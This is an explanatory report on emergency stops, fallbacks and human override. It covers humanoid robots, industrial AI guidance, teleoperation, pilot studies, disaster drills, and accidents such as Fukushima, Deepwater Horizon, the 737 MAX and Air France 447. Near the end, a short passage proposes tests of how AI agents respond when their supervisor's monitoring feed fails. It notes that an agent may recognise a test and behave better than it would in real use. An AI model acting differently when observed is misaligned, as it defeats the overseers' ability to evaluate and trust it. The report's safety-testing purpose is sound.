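*Built for the Real World*, by the Oregon company Agility Robotics, describes how the stops on its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, changed. An early version had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over when it lost contact with the controller. Agility responded by putting a safety controller on board and giving the robot a category 1 stop for lost contact. Digit can now stop without the link, but it still needs its battery, sensors and balance software to do so. Even after these changes, Agility kept each Digit behind physical barriers.

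In May 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's product chief, said that the humanoid industry lacked even the basic "easy big red button" to stop a robot, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025). Sixteen months later, Agility unveiled Digit 5, designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. This is progress, but the safe stop now depends on perception as well as balance.

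Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if those hours included no dangerous failure, they would show only that such failures happen less often than about once in 22,000 hours. The usual requirement for the most important safety functions of factory robots is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Earlier models also worked behind barriers, so their record is little evidence of how safely the new robot will share a floor with people.

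Prather and Keller doubt that failures per hour are the right measure. A balance system can fail even when every part works, because the floor is wet or somebody bumps the robot. They would measure how often the robot succeeds, and they found no standard method for testing that. One test they propose is to knock the robot off balance and record how often it reaches a safe position and how hard it lands. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a controlled stop works 999 times in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and engineers would have to repeat many of them for other floors, loads and software versions.

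Another obstacle is that most existing standards require a stop to introduce no new hazards. A humanoid in mid-stride may have to take another step or swing an arm to stay upright, and either movement could hit somebody. Prather and Keller conclude that designers of such robots can reduce the hazard of falling but can't eliminate it.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power. It was at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from Novanta, a company in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before the middle of 2028. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover homes or shops.

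China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 meters a second near people and require the robot to update its estimate of its posture at least 200 times a second, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes another Chinese standard that requires emergency stops and a safe default when a robot loses its control link, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing is a sensible default for an arm bolted to a bench, but a two-legged robot that freezes is making a category 2 stop and will fall when its battery runs out unless it sits down first.

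### Advice on AI in industrial plants

On December 3, 2025, CISA and agencies from six other countries published advice on AI in industrial control. Besides the fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation, they recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved in the decision, since trouble can escalate before operators notice it. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. The agent at the pumping station could therefore choose when to pump, but a separate cut-off should stop the pumps when the reservoir is full.

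The agencies also want operators to set thresholds at which a plant goes back to its non-AI controls. For the pumping station, the threshold might be six pump starts in an hour. The agent that switches pumps every forty seconds would reach that limit within a few minutes, and no one would have to work out why it was doing so. CISA also recommends training people who check an AI's output to use alternative sensors, including their own senses. An operator with a second gauge to compare could have caught the false level reading at Taum Sauk.

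The guidance, all of it voluntary, is weaker on testing. It recommends that operators test AI systems on separate equipment before installing them and keep evaluating them afterwards, but it doesn't recommend rehearsing the switch back to manual or ordinary control. Like other standby equipment, a fallback controller can fail without anyone noticing. If it develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average and nobody tests it for five, it has about a 40 percent chance of being broken by then. The company could find most such faults by disconnecting the agent for an hour each month, with staff on site and the reservoir full.

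### Failures the standards don't list

Many of these rules were written after an accident or a near miss, as at Salem. A design that meets a mature standard addresses the failures engineers have already recorded, which is valuable because the same failures recur. Meeting the standard doesn't prove that the design will survive a failure they haven't seen.

De-energize-to-trip works even for causes of power loss that nobody listed in advance, because any loss of power triggers the stop. It gives no protection against a fault that keeps the power flowing. A fire can melt the insulation on a bundle of cables until a live wire touches the one that feeds a valve, and the valve then stays open after the operator has cut its supply. Nuclear engineers call this a hot short and now plan for it. Before they knew of it, a plant could pass every required test and still be vulnerable to one.

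The threshold on pump starts has the same limit. An agent that switches the pumps too often will trigger it, whatever the cause, but an agent that keeps one pump running into a burst main will not, because it never reaches six starts.

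## Experiments and drills: what people can do when systems degrade

If an agent keeps pumping water into a burst main without triggering an automatic limit, the operator has to notice and step in. Experiments suggest that people cope fairly well with a slightly slow link and airline pilots can still fly by hand after years of automation. People do much worse when they have to work out which instrument is wrong, or follow a learned procedure after a surprise.

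### Driving over a slow link

A remote driver steers using video that reaches her late, and her commands take more time to get back to the vehicle. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven meters in half a second.

In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had 20 people steer a simulated car through a double lane change marked with cones. Each person drove the course five times at each of seven delays, from zero to 900 milliseconds (ms). Up to 300 ms, they kept to the path as well as they did with no delay. Their average path error was 19 percent higher at 400 ms, 59 percent higher at 500 ms and 3.7 times as high at 900 ms. Lim and colleagues put the threshold at 300 ms, partly because drivers hit more cones beyond it. But path error was clearly higher than with no delay only at 500 and 900 ms, and the increase at 400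 ms could be chance.

People are also poor at noticing a delay. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) reports three simulator experiments with delays between 74 and 289 ms. Of the 88 participants who didn't know that the delay changed between laps, only three mentioned it. Others blamed stiff brakes, sensitive steering or their own tiredness. The 88 drove about as well at the longest delay as at the shortest, and about as well as 26 people who knew the exact figure. In a fourth experiment, 18 people in a laboratory remotely drove a real vehicle on a test track. At 495 ms, most noticed that something had changed, but some thought it was the wind. Operators therefore need a display that shows the delay.

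A weak mobile signal usually degrades the video as well as delaying it. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) tested both problems together in a simulator with 25 drivers. They used two levels of video compression and added 100 or 300 ms to the equipment's existing delay of 413 ms. Average speed changed little. Drivers crashed 2.3 times as often with the longer delay, but crashes were so rare that the true effect could be anything from a 31 percent decrease to a 7.5-fold increase. The researchers also report that delay raised drivers' heart rates, but their published results show longer gaps between heartbeats too, which would mean slower heart rates. That finding should be checked before anyone builds on it.

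Shorter delays seem to do little harm. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) found that 29 students drove through a simulated city no worse with a 150 ms delay than with a 50 ms delay. A display that predicted the car's true position didn't help them, probably because they had little to gain. Musicant and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which a 500 ms delay cut speed by 30 percent and more than doubled deviation from the path. In that simulation, a predictive display reduced the deviation by about a third.

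Most of these experiments hold the delay constant, but the delay on a damaged network varies. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote driving tolerates small, steady delays better than highly variable ones. Networks also lose packets, the small blocks of data that carry video and commands, and there is less evidence about the effects of that loss. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes tests with human drivers over a real wireless network with delays of up to 500 ms, but leaves the separate effect of packet loss to future work. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) calls the effect of network faults on operators' accuracy unexplored. A threshold of 300 ms is therefore likely to be too high when a mast is failing in a storm.

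Delay matters much less for a simple stop, because a command that reaches the pumping station half a second late stops the pumps only half a second late.

### Taking over without a warning

In most studies of self-driving cars, an alarm tells the driver to take over, and researchers time the response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this work, reports average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds across studies. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 meters in 2.72 seconds and 550 meters in 19.79 seconds. The review attributes the spread to differences in drivers, traffic and what the driver was doing before the alarm. It also cites evidence that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

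A fast response isn't always a good one. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and swerve into a car she hasn't seen. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that the quality of a takeover also depends on how well the driver understands the situation, which takeover time doesn't measure.

A failed sensor may give no alarm. Liu and He (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 people in a driving simulator whose automation sometimes missed a hazard without any warning. They tested several displays, projected into the driver's view of the road, that were meant to help drivers anticipate what would happen next. Their analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. But such a display has the same weakness as the screen at Taum Sauk, because it may also leave out the hazard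 if it relies on the sensor that missed it.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested pilots' hand-flying separately from the thinking that goes with it. They used a full simulator and 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots flew well by hand. During the arrival phase, they missed 5 of 144 course, speed and altitude targets by a significant margin with the autopilot on. When the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer were both off, they missed 13, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying this way.

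The pilots had far more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. The pilots lost track of where they were and what came next, though nearly all could still operate the older radio navigation equipment.

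Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument faults and created three such faults. During the first two, other instruments in the cockpit read correctly. During the third, every airspeed reading was false, a problem similar to the one that preceded the crash of Air France 447 in 2009.

| Pilots who (out of 16) | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading | False airspeed |
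|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed off target or triggered a stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost everyone noticed each fault, but that didn't prevent the consequences. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. Only five responded to the first warning by adding thrust. Pilots who had practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

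Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also tended to trigger more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking skills fade when pilots stop following what the automation does. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the study had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Some people may just be worse at both concentrating and diagnosing faults. The copilot in the simulator had also been told not to point out problems, whereas a real copilot would. The study tested only 16 pilots, though a commentator told Inside Science that this was reasonable given the cost of such experiments.

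*Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, is less reassuring about hand-flying and concludes that automation erodes fine motor skill. This is compatible with the results of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, and also saw some rustiness.

For the pumping station, this suggests that running the pumps by hand once a month would be useful practice but not enough. The operator also needs to practice with a gauge that reads wrong, ideally without knowing which one.

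### The same failure, expected and unexpected

Pilots usually practice emergencies they know are coming. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) measured how much that helps by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice in a simulator. A sudden tailwind caused the stall, a loss of lift, by cutting the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. One time, the pilots knew a stall would come as they crossed a landmark. The other time, they believed the stall exercises were over and that they were taking part in a study of disorientation. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

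The pilots took 2.0 seconds to respond to the stall they expected and 4.1 seconds to the one they didn't. They also followed fewer steps of the recovery procedure, which they had just practiced:

| Step | Expected stall (of 20) | Unexpected stall (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Keep the nose low enough for long enough | 10 | 5 |
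| Use the trim control to help | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of these criteria when surprised, six met the same number, and none met more. All recovered the aircraft safely. The pilots responded more slowly partly because the experimenters had asked them to look away and answer a question just as the unexpected stall began. This distraction explains the skipped steps less well, since the pilots carried out most of the recovery after they had looked back.

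*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch with what somebody expects, from startle, the body's reaction to a sudden threat. In a simulator, 26 pilots sorted spoken numbers into odd and even while dealing with events such as a lightning strike, a false stall alarm and a main flight display that went blank. Each extra point of startle on a five-point scale slowed their answers by 49 ms, but surprise had no significant effect of its own.

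The two experiments measured different things, so this result only seems to conflict with the earlier one. The number-sorting task measured how much attention pilots had to spare, whereas Landman and colleagues recorded whether pilots did the right things in the right order. The pilots with the blank display also had a working backup and a clear view outside, so they didn't need to diagnose anything. Their attention recovered quickly, which supports giving operators a second display.

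Surprise matters for any time limit that a company bases on rehearsals. The earlier calculation for the pumping station allowed the operator eight minutes to notice a problem and decide, so the lease could last up to 699 seconds. Delays measured in a cockpit don't apply directly to a control room. But if the company had timed those eight minutes in announced drills, and surprise doubled them, the longest safe lease would fall to 219 seconds.

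Even these experiments probably understate the problem, because participants in a simulator know that they are safe and that something is likely to happen. The operator at the pumping station may have had two hundred quiet nights in a row and may not expect a failure.

### Switching things off on purpose

Some organizations test their systems by deliberately disabling parts of them, which engineers call chaos engineering when they do it routinely to live computer systems. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to respond. This is a good test of whether a service survives the loss of a machine, but it does little to test whether people can still reach and command the machines that remain.

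Google's drills come closer to testing the override path. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* dates the company's Disaster Recovery Testing program to 2006, and *Weathering the Unexpected* describes it as an annual, company-wide event lasting several days. The drills also cover the loss of staff, as in a 2007 exercise in which imaginary zombies overran a data center (Claburn, 2013, *Google Vs. Zombies*).

The same Network Computing article describes an imaginary earthquake near Google's headquarters that took down a data center housing several internal systems. Some engineers had arranged for their systems to switch over to workstations in the company's Mountain View offices. The workstations became unreachable because the earthquake had also disabled the service that checks who is logging in, and the engineers had not planned a backup for it.

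*Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a set of workshop notes on the program, reports that the program measures success by failure. If everything goes smoothly, the organizers should suspect that they designed the test badly. The notes also list a rule that drills must not affect outside users, which is sensible but prevents the drills from covering the failures that customers would feel most.

Electricity companies rehearse for a total blackout. Most power plants need electricity to start, so after a complete collapse a few plants have to make a *black start*, using their own batteries or diesel engines, and then supply the others. In North America, grid operators must have each of these plants tested at least once every three years to show that it can start without the grid. But a test in mild weather, with the rest of the grid running, can miss the fact that a plant's fuel supply depends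 on electricity. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, parts of the gas network lost electricity, and most of the state's black-start units broke down or lost output at some point, some because they couldn't get gas.

Drills seldom remove power, network and staff together, because doing so is expensive and could cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. In one exception, in November 2018, the US defense research agency DARPA had engineers restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while another team attacked its control systems. The pumping station's override path has five parts, which can fail in 31 combinations, and a company that switches off one part at a time tests only five of them. It doesn't need to test all 31, but the most useful place to start would be a power cut that also takes down the mobile network on a night when one operator is handling alarms from thirteen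 sites.

The company's drills also have to include everyone who would be involved in a real failure. San Francisco has asked for joint exercises with robotaxi companies, which could show how well the companies' remote staff and the city's emergency crews work together when both are busy.

### Testing an AI agent on a broken channel

We know more from published trials about whether AI agents obey a stop request than about what they do when the stop channel, the monitoring feed or a tool fails partway through a task. The studies of pilots suggest a way to test such failures. Researchers could give an agent a long task and cut its supervisor's monitoring feed halfway through without announcing it, as Casner and colleagues disabled the cockpit warnings. They could then repeat the run after announcing that the feed might fail, as Landman and colleagues did with the stall, and compare how often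 the agent reports the fault, carries on or stops.

Such an experiment would be much cheaper than one with airline pilots. If an agent reports the broken feed 90 percent of the time when it has been warned to expect trouble and 70 percent when it hasn't, about 60 runs with the warning and 60 without would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. However, an agent may recognize an artificial task as a test and behave better than it would in real use, much as pilots perform better when they know a stall is coming.

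## Accident investigations: power and sensors lost in plants and aircraft

Accidents sometimes take away power, sensors and staff together, which drills rarely do. Investigators have reconstructed a few of these accidents almost minute by minute, including those at the Fukushima nuclear plant and on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and Air France flight 447. None of the equipment used modern AI, but in each case people tried to stop a dangerous process or take over from automation after power or sensors had failed.

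### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

An earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, and the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. According to the plant's owner, TEPCO, the site lost its grid supply and the emergency diesel generators started. The protections had worked up to this point, but Unit 1 still needed cooling to remove its decay heat.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers for this. In each, steam rises from the reactor through a pipe to a tank of cold water outside the containment (the steel vessel that encloses the reactor), where it condenses, and the water runs back by gravity. The loop needs open valves but no pump. Both loops started automatically within minutes. They cooled the reactor faster than the operating rules allowed, so at 3:03 the operators stopped both, then ran loop A in short bursts by opening and closing one valve, 3A. They had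 just closed it again when the tsunami arrived, soon after 3:30.

The water flooded switchboards, generators and battery rooms. Unit 1 lost its AC power, which drove large motors, and its DC power, which ran the controls, gauges and lamps. The condenser pipes carried radioactive steam out of the containment, so a broken pipe would have drained the reactor into the surrounding building. To guard against this, a detector on each loop signaled the loop's four valves to close if steam flowed abnormally fast. The designers wired the detectors to send the same signal if they lost power, so the loss of DC power triggered it.

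But the valves had electric motors, and a motor without power leaves its valve where it is. The rule could work only if the detector lost power before the motors did. The flood seems to have cut the circuits in roughly that order. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the isolation valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. Tank A had lost some water, so the plant's owner concluded that the two valves inside the containment had not shut fully. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the tank was 65 percent full when workers measured it in October, compared with the normal 80 percent.

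The operators couldn't see any of this, because the indicator lamps had gone out with the DC power. According to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, a Japanese government inquiry, a sensor in the reactor building normally turned the pressure into a small electric current, which a converter behind the control panel turned into a reading. Both devices needed electricity. The reactor building also had a mechanical gauge, in which a curved metal tube flexes with the pressure and moves a needle. It needed no power, but somebody had to walk into the building to read it. Managers in the plant's emergency center believed for hours that the condenser was running.

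In the evening, some DC power returned, and lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed, which was a clue because 2A is normally open. At 6:18 p.m. the operators opened both valves, and the condenser gave off steam. The steam soon stopped, and the operators closed 3A seven minutes after opening it because they feared that the tank had run dry. The October measurement shows that it had not. The condenser more likely stopped steaming because too little steam was getting through the valves inside the containment, which nobody could reach.

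The water-level gauge then misled them. It works by comparing the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a reference column beside it, which should always be full. By the inquiry's figures, a difference of −78.53 kilopascals meant that the water was 3 meters below the top of the fuel, and −1.06 meant that it was 5 meters above, so each meter of water corresponds to

(78.53 − 1.06) / 8 ≈ 9.7 kilopascals.

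If heat boils one meter of water out of the reference column, the difference shrinks by about that much, and the gauge reads about a meter too high. At 9:19 p.m., after staff had connected a temporary power supply, the gauge falsely showed the water 20 centimeters above the fuel. Later calculations suggest that the water had dropped below the top of the fuel around 6 p.m.

By the early hours of March 12, the pressure in the containment was well above its design limit, so the operators needed to vent steam through the plant's stack. With power, they would have opened two valves from the control panel, and the procedure was written for a working panel. One valve had an electric motor, and the other needed compressed air and an electric signal. Both stayed shut without power, to keep radioactive material in. A little after 9 a.m., workers cranked the motor-driven valve a quarter open by hand.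 A second team set out to open the air-driven valve but turned back because of the radiation. The pressure fell only in the afternoon, after staff connected a portable compressor. About an hour later, hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the reactor building.

Closing the condenser valves on loss of power is the right response to a broken pipe, because it keeps water in the reactor. If the pipe is intact and no other cooling works, closing them removes the reactor's last source of cooling. A detector without power can't distinguish a broken pipe from an intact one. The designers had correctly applied the fail-safe principle to a broken pipe, but a blackout is a different hazard.

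It's less clear how much the rule changed the outcome, since loop A was already off when the water came. Without the rule, the operators would still have had to open valve 3A with no DC power. That would have been difficult, but 3A was outside the containment, where a person could at least try to open it by hand. The rule also closed valves that nobody could reach, which made the repair impossible.

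### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave Macondo, a newly drilled well under 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Their main protection was the blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves on the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the well.

The table below is based on the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) and the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, then the offshore drilling regulator. The first entry comes from a computer simulation.

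| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:51 | Oil and gas begin to enter the well |
| 9:42 | The crew detects the flow, with drilling mud already spilling onto the rig |
| 9:43 | The crew closes a rubber ring around the drill pipe, but it leaks |
| 9:47 | The crew closes pipe rams, a stronger seal around the pipe, and the flow from the well stops |
| 9:49 | First explosion, fed by gas that had already passed the preventer |
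| 9:52–9:56 | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button on the bridge |

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon crew took 51 minutes to notice that oil and gas were flowing into the well. In March they had missed a smaller inflow for about half an hour, and ten of the eleven people on duty then were also on duty on April 20. BP, which ran the well, had not investigated the March lapse. The rig's owner, Transocean, had also set the gas detectors so that they did not automatically trigger the general alarm. An officer on the bridge sounded it by hand after the explosion, and she testified that nobody had trained her to respond to many gas alarms at once.

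The emergency disconnect should have closed the shear ram and released the rig from the well. The engineer who pressed the button testified that the panel behaved normally, but said, "I had no hydraulics." The rig stayed attached. BOEMRE found no evidence that anyone tried the same command from the driller's panel. The explosion had probably already cut the cables or the hydraulic line. A panel that lights up in the right order shows only that the operator has given the command.

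The preventer also had an automatic function, called the deadman, in case an explosion cut the rig off from the seabed. Once armed, it was meant to close the shear ram if the preventer had lost power and communication from the rig, communication between its two control pods, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Each pod held two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to trigger the closure. But the deadman was an energize-to-trip device, meaning it needed electricity to act, and that electricity came from batteries in the pods.

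Both pods had faults. In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken or disconnected. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes that this made the pod behave as though the rig's power had failed, draining its 27-volt battery some time before the accident. Both of the pod's computers needed that battery to open the valves, so neither could act as a backup for the other once it was flat.

In the yellow pod, the valve that sent high-pressure fluid to the shear ram was miswired. Either of two wire coils could open it, and each computer powered one coil. One coil was connected backwards, so when both were on, their magnetic fields canceled and the valve stayed shut. The board concludes that the valve probably opened anyway, because one computer had a nearly dead 9-volt battery that failed in the cold at the seabed. That computer's coil stayed off, so the other coil could open the valve. Replacing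 the weak battery would have disabled the pod, because both coils would then have turned on.

So the deadman probably fired, but it didn't seal the well. The drill pipe had buckled and lay against one side of the preventer, partly outside the reach of the blades. The blades crushed and punctured the pipe without cutting through it, and the rams couldn't close.

Investigators disagree about when this happened. Det Norske Veritas' *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), commissioned by the US government, found that the evidence pointed to the morning of April 22, when a remotely operated vehicle cut a plunger on the preventer and set off another automatic closing device, but it did not rule out the deadman. The Chemical Safety Board considers April 20 more likely, though it does not claim certainty either. It relies partly on a second round of court-ordered tests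 whose results had not been public. These tests showed that some of the earlier test equipment had worked the wrong way round, so examiners powered both coils of the yellow valve when they thought they were powering one, and one when they thought they were powering both. The board also rejects Transocean's theory that the blue pod fired successfully and its battery ran down afterward.

They also disagree about why the pipe bent. Det Norske Veritas attributes it to the force of the oil and gas flowing up the well. The board attributes it to the difference in pressure between the inside and outside of the pipe after the crew had closed the pipe rams. If the board is right, the crew had stopped the flow at 9:47, and the deadman reopened the well a few minutes later by puncturing the pipe. On either account, the trapped pipe would have kept the shear ram from sealing the well, whatever triggered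 the ram, so better batteries and wiring alone would not have prevented the spill.

The remotely operated vehicles were the last way to command the blowout preventer. At 11:30 p.m. on April 21, one of them failed to cut the plunger. At 1:15 the next morning, an attempt to raise the ram's hydraulic pressure also failed. At 2:45 a vehicle cut the control cables to imitate the loss of signal that should trigger the deadman, and at 7:30 another vehicle cut the plunger. Nobody could tell from the vehicles' cameras whether the ram had closed. The pilots could not raise the pressure until April 26, after leaking fittings had been repaired. Det Norske Veritas recommended a direct way to check the position of the rams, and backup controls as capable as the main ones. Eleven people died on the rig, and almost five million barrels of oil had escaped by the time the flow stopped, 87 days after the explosion.

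Routine tests missed these faults because they didn't cover the emergency equipment. The crew tested the preventer weekly, but they used the low-pressure circuit, which closes the ram when no pipe is in the way. Emergencies used the high-pressure circuit. No US rule or recommended industry practice called for testing the deadman. Unlike the trip breakers at Salem, the miswired valve would have passed a test of each coil separately, because it failed only when both were on.

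### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which tilted the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the main wing seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that a supplier had calibrated wrongly, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times with the electric trim switches on his control column, which tilt the stabilizer back. Neither pilot used the two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor, a working override they didn't know they needed. Few people outside Boeing had heard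 of MCAS before the crash, which killed 189 people, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Regulators then had airlines give their pilots written instructions for the cut-out switches, but did not require formal training.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had those instructions on March 10, 2019. The left sensor failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa and MCAS pushed the nose down, as Ethiopia's transport minister explained in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022). Within about a minute of the first push, the pilots had used the cut-out switches to stop the motor. But the plane was still badly out of trim, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. Their only remaining way to move the stabilizer was the trim wheel, which works by hand through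 cables and a long screw, and they couldn't turn it.

With the stabilizer set nose-down, the pilots had to hold the nose up by pulling on the column, which moves the elevator, a flap hinged to the stabilizer's rear edge. Air pressure on the two surfaces jams the screw, and the load grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. According to Aviation Week, Ethiopia's investigators concluded that the manual trim wheel would not move above 220 knots if the stabilizer was 2.5 degrees or more out of position. The aircraft was flying faster than 340 knots, where the load is about 2.4 times as high as at 220. A single full push by MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees, so at that speed one uncorrected push was enough to leave the pilots unable to turn the wheel.

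The pilots switched the motor back on, which restored electric trim but also reconnected MCAS. The system pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have saved the flight. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) says that the Ethiopian final report blamed only Boeing and called the dive unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its French counterpart objected. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps Ethiopian Final Report Max Crash* (2022), the NTSB argued that the pilots should have held the electric trim switches until the nose was level and only then cut the trim motor, which would have kept the forces on the column manageable even with the motor off. The NTSB also wanted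 the report to examine whether the crew understood how airspeed affected those forces. Ethiopia left the NTSB's comments out of the report, and the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

The NTSB is probably right that the aircraft was recoverable at the start, but the override worked only if the pilots trimmed first, then cut the motor, and kept the speed down. They had to do this while a stall warning, triggered by the same faulty sensor, shook the captain's control column. The Independent reported that, according to the Ethiopian investigation, the crew followed the prescribed steps and still lost the aircraft, which can happen when pilots follow a checklist in good faith but miss a condition that its authors took for granted.

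On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two cut-out switches disconnected only the automatic trim and left the pilots' own trim switches working. On the MAX, either switch cut off both, so pilots could not use them to stop the automatic trim without losing their own trim switches. Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree.

### Air France 447

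Comparing sensors and disconnecting the automation when they disagree is sensible, but someone then has to fly the aircraft. The Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009 had this protection for its airspeed readings, which came from pitot probes, small tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals entered the probes faster than their heaters could melt them, and the readings became inconsistent. The flight computers worked as designed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they rejected the data, switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and reverted to a mode with fewer safeguards against extreme maneuvers.

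Air France 447's autopilot switched off at 2:10:05 a.m. universal time. The captain had left for a rest break a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It then fell with its nose still raised and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had switched off. All 228 people on board died.

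On Air France Flight 447, the airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. Power never failed, the controls responded, and lowering the nose early enough would have recovered the aircraft. The override path failed at the "decide" step. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure and that neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. News Tribune's *Faulty data misled pilot Brazil France crash* reports that the pilot couldn't tell whether the aircraft was stalling or flying too fast. Those conditions call for opposite responses. The article also reports that another alarm rang for 34 seconds, filling the cockpit with noise.

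The stall warning became misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the sensor data as invalid and silenced the warning, so it stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. Lowering the nose was correct, but to someone who already doubted the instruments, it seemed to cause the problem. The two pilots' side-sticks also did not move together, so one pilot couldn't feel that the other was holding the nose up.

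Some of this matches the simulator trials with false airspeed readings. It also suggests a different handover, in which software holds the current nose angle and engine power and tells the crew what it has lost. In level cruise, an aircraft can fly safely on those settings for some time without any airspeed reading, which would have given the crew time to think. However, the software would have to work without airspeed data, and holding those settings would be wrong for an aircraft that was already climbing steeply or stalling when the data failed.

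The probes were a known weakness. Air France had begun replacing them two days before the crash. According to the final report, as quoted by AVweb, Europe's aviation regulator had studied earlier icing events and confirmed they were serious, but decided not to make replacement compulsory.

### What the accidents have in common

| Accident | Where the override path broke | What people couldn't see | Backup that failed or came late |
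|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Unit 1 | Noticing, then carrying out | Whether the cooling valves were open | Opening vents by hand |
| Deepwater Horizon | Noticing, sending, then reaching a safe state | Whether the shear ram had closed | Deadman |
| 737 MAX, first crash | Deciding | That MCAS was moving the stabilizer | Cut-out switches, unused |
| 737 MAX, second crash | Carrying out | That the trim wheel would be too hard to turn | Trim wheel |
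| Air France 447 | Deciding | That the aircraft had stalled | Hand-flying without airspeed |

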